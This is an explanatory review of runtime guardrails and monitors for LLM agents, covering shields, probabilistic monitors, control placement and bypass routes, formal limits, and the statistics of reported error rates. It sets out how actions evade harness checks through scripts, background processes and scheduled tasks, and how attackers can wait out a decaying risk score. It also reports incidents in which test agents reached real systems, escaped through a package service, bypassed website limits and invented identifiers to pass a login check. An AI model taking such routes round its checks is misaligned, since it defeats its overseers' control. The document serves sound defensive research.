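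Even with MENTOR, agents were unreliable on retail tasks. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts on 40% of the tasks, up from 21%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 26%, up from 23%. A run fails if the agent breaks a rule or leaves the task unfinished, so these figures don't measure how many rule violations the shield missed.

Small models sometimes did not follow MENTOR's advice. In one simulated medical task, Llama 3.1 had to check which foods were available before giving a patient one that contains magnesium. MENTOR blocked its attempt to hand over milk and suggested checking the inventory. Llama tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. When MENTOR changed the probabilities instead, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the task. Across the simulated medical tasks, Llama succeeded in all five attempts on 9% of tasks with advice and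 on 42% with changed probabilities.

But small models sometimes follow advice. On banking tasks from another test suite, AgentOrca, the share of tasks Llama completed in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76% with advice, but only to 43% with changed probabilities. Developers would have to test both methods on their own tasks.

MENTOR's protection depends on the labeler as well as the rules. On the medical tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on only 2% to 7% with any of five open-weight models that had no special training. The agent did better with no shield, succeeding in all five attempts on about a third of the tasks. A small labeler can still work well if it is trained for the job, as a 4-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68%.

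In the shop, if the labeler mislabeled an email as proof of a return, the game would be in the wrong state and the shield would allow a refund it should have blocked. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes, and Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that require conversation with people.

### Estimating the chance of harm

A strict shield assumes that any event in its description might happen next. If harm is always possible, however unlikely, no state is in W and the shield has no safe action to offer. A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action when the chance of later harm is too high. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes such methods for systems with random behaviour. If its model's probabilities are right, a probabilistic shield can keep the chance of harm below a limit, but it cannot rule harm out.

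Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, apply a similar idea to language-model agents. ProbGuard learns how an agent tends to behave from recordings of earlier runs:

1. Developers choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The software counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other. It can add 1 to the count of each possible move, so that a move absent from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.
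3. The resulting model, a Markov chain, gives the risk r(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. This risk is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for runs that have ended safely. For all other states it is r(s) = Σ P(s′|s) r(s′), the average risk of the possible next states.
4. During a run, ProbGuard looks up the current state's risk and intervenes if it exceeds a limit.

Suppose the shop's assistant adopts an account number from an email with probability 0.2, then pays that account with probability 0.5. The risk of an improper payment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 at the start and 0.5 once the assistant has adopted the number. A monitor with a limit of 0.3 would therefore let every run begin and stop it at the second step, before any money moves. Other limits would have different effects:

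| Risk limit | When the monitor stops the run | Runs stopped | Runs with an improper payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | never | 0% | 10% |
| 0.3 | after the assistant adopts the number | 20% | 0% |
| 0.05 | at the start | 100% | 0% |

Half of the runs stopped at the 0.3 limit would have ended safely. At the 0.05 limit, 90% would have.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue. The researchers set a minimum probability of staying safe, which the table converts to a risk limit.

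| Response | Risk limit | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at the 50% limit. But one run in seven was still unsafe, so a warning alone would be too weak for payments.

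False alarms were a serious problem in a second test, which used a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios. With a 70% risk limit, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, one of them only 0.01 seconds before. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead with a 30% limit, but that limit also flagged every safe run.

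These tests do not come with a guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but they say the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 to be 95% confident that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. Even enough runs would not fix a model whose chosen facts left out something important. For example, a chain that records only whether the assistant has adopted an account number would assign the same risk whether or not a clerk had verified the number.

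The probabilities also describe past behaviour. An attacker who writes a more persuasive email could raise the chance of adoption well above 0.2, and ProbGuard doesn't update its model during use. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve is safer in this respect because it covers every event in its description, however unlikely.

### Replacing the action instead of refusing

Stopping an agent isn't always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act leaves the car on course for a crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard that can act in the agent's place. It follows the design of a safety filter, which control engineers use to keep robots and vehicles within safe limits. A monitor predicts whether the agent's proposed action would make harm unavoidable. If it would, a fallback supplies a different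 action.

ReGuard learns both parts by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Instead of a reward for completing a task, the simulator returns a margin ℓ, the distance from failure. For a shopping agent, this is the budget minus the cost of the cart. The value of a situation is

V = max over policies (min over time ℓ(sₜ)),

the smallest margin the agent would ever have if it did everything possible to stay safe. If V is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. This differs from a safety budget, which averages costs, because a large margin at one moment cannot make up for a failure at another.

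Suppose an agent has a $50 budget at checkout and a cart with items costing $40, $35, $20 and $20, and it can remove only two of them. The first removal determines whether it can still meet the budget.

| First item removed | Lowest possible total at checkout | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | +$10 |
| $35 | $40 | +$10 |
| $20 | $55 | −$5 |

Removing a $20 item lowers the total, but the agent can then no longer get under budget. A well-trained monitor would detect this, and the fallback would remove the $40 or $35 item instead. A rule that checked the total at checkout would catch the problem too late to fix it.

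Pandya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the guardrail and tested it in three settings. In the first, it steered a simulated car around obstacles using only a text description of the scene.

| Model steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgements of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
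| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Guardrail with exact data on the car's surroundings | 85.2% | 13.2% |

Neither GPT model was trained for this task, so the model trained on judgements of single actions is a better comparison. That comparison suggests that learning from eventual outcomes helps considerably. But ReGuard's monitor was overconfident, rating as safe 44% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover.

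ReGuard also produced the highest success rates when it protected three other Llama agents and intervened only when its monitor detected danger. A version of Llama Guard trained for the same task had fewer failures, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a moving car cannot do. Adding a fallback to Llama Guard barely helped because it had learned to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, and by the time it detected one, it was often too late to steer away.

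The second setting was a shopping site with a $50 budget. ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same Llama model without the training. GPT-4o also met it for seven. Eight carts are too few to show much, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may not need a special guardrail for a task this simple.

In the third setting, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. When it advised only at moments of danger, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who responded only to urgent advice, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard the correct steering action in advance, so this test shows only that it could word advice persuasively.

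ReGuard lacks a strict shield's guarantee because training only approximates V. It also requires a simulator that reliably detects when harm has occurred, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is hard to build for many agents. The shop could simulate a spending limit accurately, but simulating how dishonest customers behave would be much harder. A fallback is also less valuable for refunds than for driving, since sending a doubtful case to a clerk usually causes only a delay.

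## Which of an agent's actions do runtime controls never check?

A runtime control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. The shop's refund rule runs before `issue_refund`, so it checks every refund that goes through that function. But suppose the shop also lets its assistant run short scripts to prepare sales reports, and keeps the payment system's password on the same computer. A script could then connect to the payment system and send money without calling `issue_refund`, and even a perfectly written refund rule would not check that payment.

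Ideally, runtime controls would provide what security engineers call complete mediation, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as ensuring that every way to perform an operation goes through a security check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari measure how far the controls on agents fall short of this.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

The researchers list 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. Many of them involve tool servers, which are separate programs that supply tools to an agent, either over the web or on the agent's own computer. The researchers then work out which routes a control could check from each of eight placements:

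- no control at all, as a baseline
- a gateway between the harness and its web-based tool servers
- the same gateway, with other outgoing network traffic blocked
- the same again, with tool servers on the agent's own computer also routed through the gateway
- permission checks in the harness
- permission checks in the harness plus a gateway
- a rule engine inside the harness's own process, such as Progent
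- the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open files, start other programs or use the network

An action is "checked" if it goes through the control, "prevented" if something outside the rule set blocks it, such as a network filter, and "bypassed" if it takes effect without meeting either. The table shows which routes four of the set-ups would check. The harness column covers three placements because adding a gateway or using a rule engine gives the same results.

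| Route | Gateway for web-based tools | Gateway for all tool servers, other traffic blocked | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | no | no | yes | no |
| Tool in the harness that acts directly on files or the network | no | no | no | yes |
| Program that the harness starts | no | no | yes | yes |
| Program that keeps running after the call ends | no | no | no | yes |
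| Direct network connection | no | prevented | no | yes |
| Helper program on the same computer | no | no | no | yes |
| Call to a web-based tool server | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Call to a local tool server through its input and output | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Call to a local tool server through another channel | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tool that calls another tool server | depends | depends | no | yes |
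| Work delegated to another agent | depends | depends | depends | yes |
| Task handed to a scheduler or similar service | no | no | no | depends |
| Effect of the model's text without a tool call | no | depends | no | yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | no | no | no | yes |

A gateway for web-based tools reliably checks one route, the harness checks five, and the kernel could check 13. Five routes bypass every control placed above the kernel: direct operations by a tool, helper programs, scheduled tasks, programs that keep running after the call ends, and requests from a tool server. For example, the harness could approve the command that starts the shop's report script, but it wouldn't check anything the script does after the call ends.

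"Bypassed" can make a control sound weaker than it is. *guardscope* gives Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example of direct operations, but Claude Code checks some requests to edit files before carrying them out. The harness can check these requests, but not the file operations that follow. The harness column also leaves out sandboxes such as Codex's, which would prevent some of the network connections that the table marks as unchecked.

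The list of routes may be incomplete. The researchers drew it up from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models.

### Predictions against the kernel's record

To test the predictions, the researchers used 15 prepared actions. These are not one for each route. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start programs, read credentials or open network connections. Each test works like this:

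1. The test software sets up a harness and a control, then tries an action that the rules must deny. It continues only if the control blocks the action and logs the denial.
2. It feeds the prepared actions to the harness. No language model takes part, so every control faces the same actions.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happens on the computer.
4. The software compares the control's log with the sensor's record. If the log claims a denial but the action took effect anyway, the software reports the discrepancy.

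Microsoft's gateway for web-based tools checked only calls to those tools. Blocking other outgoing traffic also stopped both direct network connections. Checks in the harness covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions.

The researchers tested ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a control that runs in the kernel. It checked seven actions and missed eight, including every tool call. A kernel control checks an operation only if its developers have attached a hook for it, and ActPlane had no hooks for tool calls or for one kind of network traffic. The figure of 13 routes is therefore the number a kernel control could check, and an installed product may check fewer.

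The two kinds of control missed almost opposite sets of actions. The researchers did not run the two together, so the last row below is calculated from the separate results.

| | Tool calls checked | Other actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Harness checks plus a gateway | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| ActPlane in the kernel | 0 of 7 | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 7 of 7 | 7 of 8 |

Adding more layers of controls does not always mean that more actions are checked. With a gateway added to the harness's checks, the controls had more information about each web request but checked no additional actions. The researchers conclude that combining placements above the kernel adds information but not coverage. That is true of the five routes that all of these placements miss, but combinations can still stop more actions. For example, harness checks with a network filter would check five other routes and block a sixth.

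The tests exercised only four of the 15 routes: direct operations, direct network connections, and calls to web-based and local tool servers. The other results come from analyzing the designs. An action counts as checked even if the control judged it incorrectly, so a gateway whose rules allowed every refund would get full credit for coverage. The kernel results come from a single product, which ran on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

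### Seeing more and understanding less

The kernel can record nearly everything an agent does, but it has little information about why. Suppose the assistant refunds $38 for order 4417 through a web-based tool. Each placement gives the control different information:

| Placement | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|
| Harness | the call to `issue_refund`, the order, the amount and the session it belongs to |
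| Gateway | the same call and arguments, plus the request's technical headers |
| Kernel | a program opened a connection to the payment system's address |

A kernel control could block connections to unknown addresses, but it couldn't apply the $50 approval limit, because its records don't include the amount. They also don't show which tool call caused an operation, and they mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated programs.

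*AgentKernel* (2026) notes that a check on a tool call's meaning can't control what the tool's code does once it starts. It also notes that a check in the kernel can't distinguish a file write based on sound reasoning from one based on a false entry planted in the agent's memory, since both are the same operation.

ActPlane tries to give kernel checks more context. A language model, possibly the agent itself, uses the project's files to translate a written rule into conditions on operating system events. For example, "run tests before committing" can become a rule that blocks the commit command unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The agent can add rules for itself, but it can't weaken those loaded before it started.

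ActPlane also tracks data with labels, much as FIDES does, but it attaches them to files and running programs. A program that reads a labelled file gets the label and passes it on to any program it starts. The shop could label the file that holds its payment password and forbid labelled programs from using the network, with an exception for the refund tool. This would stop the report script from paying anyone with that password, even if it started another program to do so.

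Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 prepared runs by coding agents, 114 of which broke a rule. Some broke it with a direct command, and others with a forbidden step hidden inside a script or another file.

| | Violations detected | Compliant runs handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | 77% | 18 of 76 |
| Three controls that check tool calls | 34–40% | 24–28 of 76 |

The other three controls, a language model, pattern matching and FIDES, did about as well as ActPlane on direct commands but caught almost none of the violations inside other files. Zheng and colleagues designed the test to include such indirect routes, so it favours their system, but it is still good evidence that checks on tool calls miss much of what a script does. The result is also consistent with ActPlane's poor coverage of tool calls in *guardscope*, because the rules in this test concerned effects on the computer,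 where ActPlane does have hooks.

ActPlane's main weakness in this test was the translation of written rules. Overly broad rules caused 17 of its 18 errors on compliant runs, and overly narrow rules let violations through. ActPlane added only 1.9% to the running time of an agent's recorded tool calls when 32 rules were loaded but none were triggered.

Even with better translation, the kernel could not check every rule. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects that use coding agents. Only 45% concerned events that ActPlane's hooks could check. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, and 17% concerned things like reasoning or writing style. A rule that forbids a program by name also misses a different program that does the same thing.

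*AgentKernel* proposes linking the two levels. Before a tool starts, a first check uses the requester's identity, the source of the inputs and the tool's declared needs to produce a list of permitted system operations. The kernel enforces this list while the tool runs, which would limit the damage from a faulty or malicious tool.

### Where existing products sit

Most existing controls cover a narrow range of actions. Toyoda and colleagues place 12 gateways and two Microsoft cloud services in the group that checks only calls to web-based tool servers, though some can also work in wider set-ups. Claude Code's permission system runs in the harness. CaMeL, FIDES, RTBAS and APPA run in the harness's process, so their labels do not follow data through a running script. In the kernel group, only ActPlane applies rules to individual actions, and the other entry consists of platforms that isolate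 programs.

Ease of deployment may be one reason for this, since a kernel control has to run on the same computer as the agent, while a gateway can run elsewhere on the network. The classification counts systems rather than users, so it doesn't show how many agents have each kind of protection. It also includes research prototypes, and most entries are based on documentation or source code rather than tests.

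### Boundaries that were missing

Developers can overestimate how many of an agent's actions their controls check. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which presents an operating-system gate for agents' tool calls, claimed that the gate checked all 123 routes from the agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a measured count showed 59 routes, 43 of which the gate checked.

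In 2026, several AI companies found that their agents had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three affected organisations. The test machines should have been offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar misconfiguration in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Google and Meta also traced incidents to test environments mistakenly left online.

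In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them how they could use it. OpenAI's agents were in an environment with no direct internet access when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI (2026) reports that they got out through the environment's one permitted opening, an internal service for installing software packages.

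These incidents are weak evidence about the guardrails in commercial agents, because the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. They are stronger evidence that companies should test a boundary before relying on it. The testers could have discovered that the machines were online by trying a forbidden connection before each run, much as *guardscope* tries a forbidden action. This check would probably have missed the flaw in OpenAI's package service, because the machines were supposed to be able to reach that service.

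A company can also remove a route instead of checking it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. The shop could similarly move its payment password to the server that enforces the refund rule, so that the report script would have no password to pay with even if it reached the payment system.

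## What can a runtime guardrail guarantee in principle?

Even a guardrail that checks every action can't enforce every requirement. Computer scientists worked out the basic limits for conventional software in the early 2000s, and researchers have since extended those results to language-model agents.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that monitors that stop a program when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing later can undo it.

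The shop's rule that refunds above $50 need approval is a safety property. An unapproved $60 refund breaks the rule whatever the assistant does next, so a monitor can enforce the rule by halting the assistant just before that refund. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* require that the monitor gain control at every relevant event and that nobody can tamper with it. The report script that pays customers without calling `issue_refund` would violate the first requirement.

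"Every complaint is eventually answered" is not a safety property, because the rule is never definitely broken. However long a complaint has waited, the assistant could still answer it. A guardrail can't enforce the rule by halting the assistant, since that would prevent any answer.

With a two-day deadline, a violation would happen at a definite time, but the monitor couldn't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) set out to refine Schneider's result, and Ray credits them with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. To meet the deadline, the shop would need something that acts, such as software that sends old complaints to a clerk.

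### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert its own. They called these monitors edit automata.

Suppose the shop requires every refund to be followed eventually by an entry in its accounts. A monitor that can only halt the assistant must allow or block the refund before it is clear whether the entry will follow. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the assistant submits the entry and then release both, so no refund is paid without an entry.

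Ray proves that a guardrail can't enforce this kind of rule if it has to decide on each irreversible payment immediately. Holding the payment back isn't always practical either, because an assistant that waits for the payment confirmation before writing the entry would wait forever. A simpler solution is a single tool that makes the payment and records it.

Edit automata don't solve the problem of unanswered complaints. They can't hold back a customer's email. They could insert an automatic reply, but this would satisfy the rule only if the shop counts an acknowledgement as an answer.

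### What changes when the program is an agent

Ray's theory of certified runtime safety covers four complications that the classical results leave out:

- A guardrail may have to rely on fallible judgements, such as whether a photo shows a broken kettle.
- Some actions, such as payments, are irreversible.
- Tool calls can contain unlimited data, including any amount or account number.
- Untrusted text, such as a customer's email, can influence what the agent proposes.

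No single theorem covers all four, so each guarantee applies only under its own assumptions.

The strongest guarantee assumes that the guardrail always has correct answers to factual questions, such as whether the customer has logged in. Ray calls a guardrail sound if no run breaks the rule, whatever the agent proposes, and transparent if it never changes a run that follows the rule. Ray proves that a guardrail can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the guardrail can recognise, from the record it keeps, every history that still complies. Letting the guardrail substitute a different action doesn't make more rules enforceable, though it can preserve some useful work.

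A guardrail therefore depends as much on what the log records as on its rules. If the shop's log doesn't show which order an approval was for, no rule language can enforce a rule that depends on that information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from recorded attacks in existing test suites.

Unlimited data makes it harder to check rules before use. A developer might want to know whether a rule set can ever block anything, since one that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. A program can always answer it if counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Rules restricted in this way can still express login requirements and daily limits per recipient. The restriction would exclude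 a rule that compares a customer's total refunds with their total purchases, if the guardrail keeps both totals itself. The guardrail could still enforce that rule, but the developer could no longer be sure that an automatic check would always work.

### Certifying a fallible judge

A guardrail that relies on a model's judgement can only limit the probability of a violation. For a single decision, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to find the lowest possible false-block rate for any given miss rate. No combination of judges can do better with the same information. More information can help, which is a reason to show the judge the order record as well as the email.

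Developers can also certify a judge by using known violations to set its threshold. If a run has at most H calls and the shop accepts a probability δ of an unsafe run, the judge must miss no more than δ/H of the violations. The probability that a run contains a missed violation is then at most H × δ/H = δ.

Suppose the shop will tolerate improper refunds in at most 1% of runs, and each run has up to 30 calls. The judge can then miss at most 0.033% of improper calls. The standard calibration method needs at least 2,999 known violations to certify that rate, even if the judge catches them all. Calibrating on whole runs reduces the minimum to 99 runs, but then the complete runs, not just the individual violations, must be representative of future ones.

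Both versions assume that future violations resemble the known ones, and an attacker can break this assumption. If changes to the text the judge reads can raise its miss rate by up to η, the limit rises to δ + Hη. If η is one percentage point, the shop's 1% limit becomes 31%. In Ray's tests, a short addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, which would make the certificate worthless.

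### The price in lost tasks

Ray calibrated 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo. With a 5% limit on missed violations, every judge had to block every instruction because the sample was too small. The standard method needs at least 19 violations for calibration at that limit, and only half of the sample's 35 were available. With a 10% limit, one judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked more than three quarters of the acceptable instructions.

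Ray also tested two guardrails on a live agent, with 949 runs in each condition. The agent was a small model that completed few tasks even without a guardrail.

| | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The stricter guardrail prevented most of the attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a quarter. The milder one had no statistically significant effect on attacks.

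Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter guardrail prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray proves that unguarded runs and a judge's error rates are not, in general, enough to determine how much a guardrail will have to block in use. For example, two agents might behave identically until a guardrail blocks them, and then one gives up while the other tries another unsafe action.

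Guardrails don't always reduce the useful work an agent completes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed checks before each action raised task success, because they stopped mistakes that the agent could not have repaired later. Hong and colleagues found the same with simple rules. The large loss of useful work in Ray's tests came from small, fallible judges, so it is weak evidence about how much a precise rule would reduce useful work.

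### Why safe runs can add up to a violation

Many guardrails reset with each run, even if the agent keeps working for weeks. Suppose the shop lets its assistant refund each customer up to $100 a month without a clerk, but the guardrail's running total returns to zero after every run. The guardrail would approve three $50 refunds to the same customer in one month if each came in a separate run, and the customer would receive $150.

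Keeping the total between runs would fix this, but memory isn't always enough. Suppose a manager approves a $300 refund on Monday and cancels the approval on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the request is submitted again with Monday's approval attached. If the guardrail can inspect only the request and the approval, it can't distinguish this request from one whose approval is still valid.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a better judge can't help in this situation. If everything a guardrail can inspect is equally likely in an attack and in honest work, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To catch 90% of attacks, it would have to flag 90% of honest cases. Checking the list of cancelled approvals before the payment solves the problem. The theorem's assumption is demanding because the probabilities must match across all the runs taken together, including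 anything the agent recalls from earlier ones. Clearing the guardrail's memory doesn't produce such a match by itself.

Their system, LoopHarness, surrounds an existing guardrail and keeps several records between runs:

- rejected requests and the approvals that people have issued
- a protected log of the agent's memory, which shows whether someone has altered an entry or marked it as more trustworthy without authorisation
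- a risk score based on evidence of attacks
- a count of suspicious irreversible actions, with a limit at which the agent stops
- the agent's current permissions, which shrink as the risk score rises

If a guardrail relies on a risk score that fades with time, an attacker can get past it by waiting. Suppose a suspicious event sets the score to 0.8, the score falls by 30% after each quiet run, and the guardrail blocks risky tasks while the score is at least 0.5. The score is 0.56 after one quiet run and 0.39 after two, so the guardrail stops blocking risky tasks after the second. LoopHarness therefore stops the score from fading once the agent or its input has broken a definite rule, for example by reusing an old approval.

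### A limit that doesn't grow with time

Wu, Jia and colleagues prove that, however many runs the agent completes, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ_M.

B is the limit on suspicious actions, m is the maximum number of irreversible actions in one run, and δ_M is the minimum probability that LoopHarness catches a run with an unauthorised action that its rules accept. The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that break the rules. The agent stops when the count reaches B, but it may take a few more actions before the next count. The second part covers actions that need a judgement. On average, at most 1/δ_M runs with such actions occur before LoopHarness catches one and halts, and each run contains at most m actions.

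With B = 3, m = 2 and δ_M = 0.25, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 + 8 = 12 improper refunds. The first three terms add up to 4, which is a firm maximum for refunds that break the rules and doesn't depend on any model's judgement. The remaining 8 is an average that depends on the detection rate, which nobody has shown to hold against every possible attack. The proof also assumes that every irreversible action passes through one gate and that nobody can reset the count.

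### What LoopHarness achieved

Wu, Jia and colleagues tested LoopHarness on sequences of ten tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, with 1,000 attacks in each condition. Between 88.4% and 97.6% of the attacks succeeded against the other set-ups, compared with 0.1% against LoopHarness. Without attacks, the agent completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% with no protection.

The comparison favours LoopHarness because each type of attack broke a rule that one of its components was built to enforce, and the other set-ups mostly lacked the records needed to detect the violation. More conventional attacks, which left evidence within a single run, succeeded only 6.2% of the time over 20 runs against an ordinary guardrail, and never against LoopHarness. The tests used one combination of models and one random seed.

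A test of the risk score alone confirmed that attackers can wait for it to fade. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after different numbers of quiet runs.

| Quiet runs | Score cleared after each run | Score fades | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

Keeping the score permanently also lets an attacker disrupt legitimate work. When an attacker tried only to trigger the permanent score, the agent never completed all its legitimate tasks. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the score, so one malicious email might stop the shop's assistant from issuing refunds. The shop would need a clerk to investigate the alarm and restore the assistant's permissions.

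### Does any system guarantee a whole task?

Dantas and colleagues conclude from their review of 38 studies that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. They consider Google's VeriGuard the closest. It proves properties of a rule set before deployment and then uses those rules to filter actions, but developers have to specify all the rules in advance.

The review is too incomplete to settle the question. When the researchers repeated their search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant papers that it did not include, ten of them published before the original search. CaMeL, FIDES and LeanGuard are not among its 38 studies either.

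When a stated rule is a safety property, a runtime guardrail can guarantee that no action in the run breaks it by blocking the first action that would. Dantas and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor can't assess actions the agent has not yet generated, but this guarantee doesn't require it to. LeanGuard's proof covers every possible history of calls, and a strict shield covers every event in its description.

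These guarantees depend on correct rules, which are hard to produce automatically. In one test the review cites, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. Results may differ for the shop's refund rules, and newer models may do better at that task. He and Yu add that rules on an agent's actions don't guarantee what those actions do in other systems. For example, a payment provider could process an approved $38 refund twice.

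None of the systems described here can guarantee that an agent finishes its task correctly. A guardrail that refuses a bad refund can't make the model find a good one. In the experiment where guardrails blocked most unsafe actions but few tasks succeeded, agents running on two small open-weight models kept inventing customer identifiers to get past the login check. CaMeL's extension comes closer because it can reject a plan that never resolves a ticket, but it can't guarantee that the plan does what the user wanted or that every tool will work.

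## How far can the reported reliability figures be trusted?

A published error rate is an estimate from a limited number of test cases. The uncertainty due to sample size is easy to calculate. The rest depends on who ran the test, how they chose and labelled the cases, and whether attackers could adapt to the guardrail.

### How much a small sample can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from only 52 overreaching actions, about nine of which were missed. If those actions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 9% to 30%. If the shop's assistant proposed 20 improper refunds a month, a judge with a miss rate in that range would let through between two and six on average. The false-block rate of 0.4% is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 calls.

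These intervals account only for chance, and the 52 actions were not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to compare designs. A design chosen this way usually does a little worse on new cases.

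Even when a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. After n independent trials with no failures, it is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. These attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and repeating one scenario reveals little about others. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of about 4%, compared with 0.4% if all 720 attempts are treated as independent.

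Measuring how consistent a model's verdicts are also requires repeated runs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tests Claude models as reviewers of code changes, reports that its twenty repeats can only show that the rate of changed verdicts is below about 16%.

### From one call to a whole session

Auto mode's 0.4% false-block rate is per call. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n acceptable calls is 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ, which is 55% for 200 calls and 98% for 1,000.

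The average number of false blocks in 200 calls is 0.8 whether or not errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a classifier that wrongly blocks a command once may block it every time. The false blocks then fall in fewer sessions, with several in each.

One engineering team in Vorwerck's article found an auto mode denial in about 10% of its session transcripts. If each call had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 10% of 26-call sessions would contain a false block. The team's sessions may have been that short, or the false blocks may have clustered in fewer sessions. Some of the denials were presumably correct, but the 10% figure counts them together with the mistakes.

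### When two layers fail together

Suppose the shop uses two checks that each miss 10% of improper refunds. Out of 1,000 improper refunds, the first check lets 100 through. If the checks fail independently, the second catches 90 of those, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If both fail on the same refunds, the second catches none, and the combined miss rate is still 10%. To measure the combined rate, the shop has to test the second check on the refunds the first one missed.

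In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human testers, the two tended to miss the same dangerous commands, probably because some commands look harmless to both people and models. The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that auto mode allowed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). If the two had failed independently, the testers would have missed about 100 of those 116 commands, but they missed 110.

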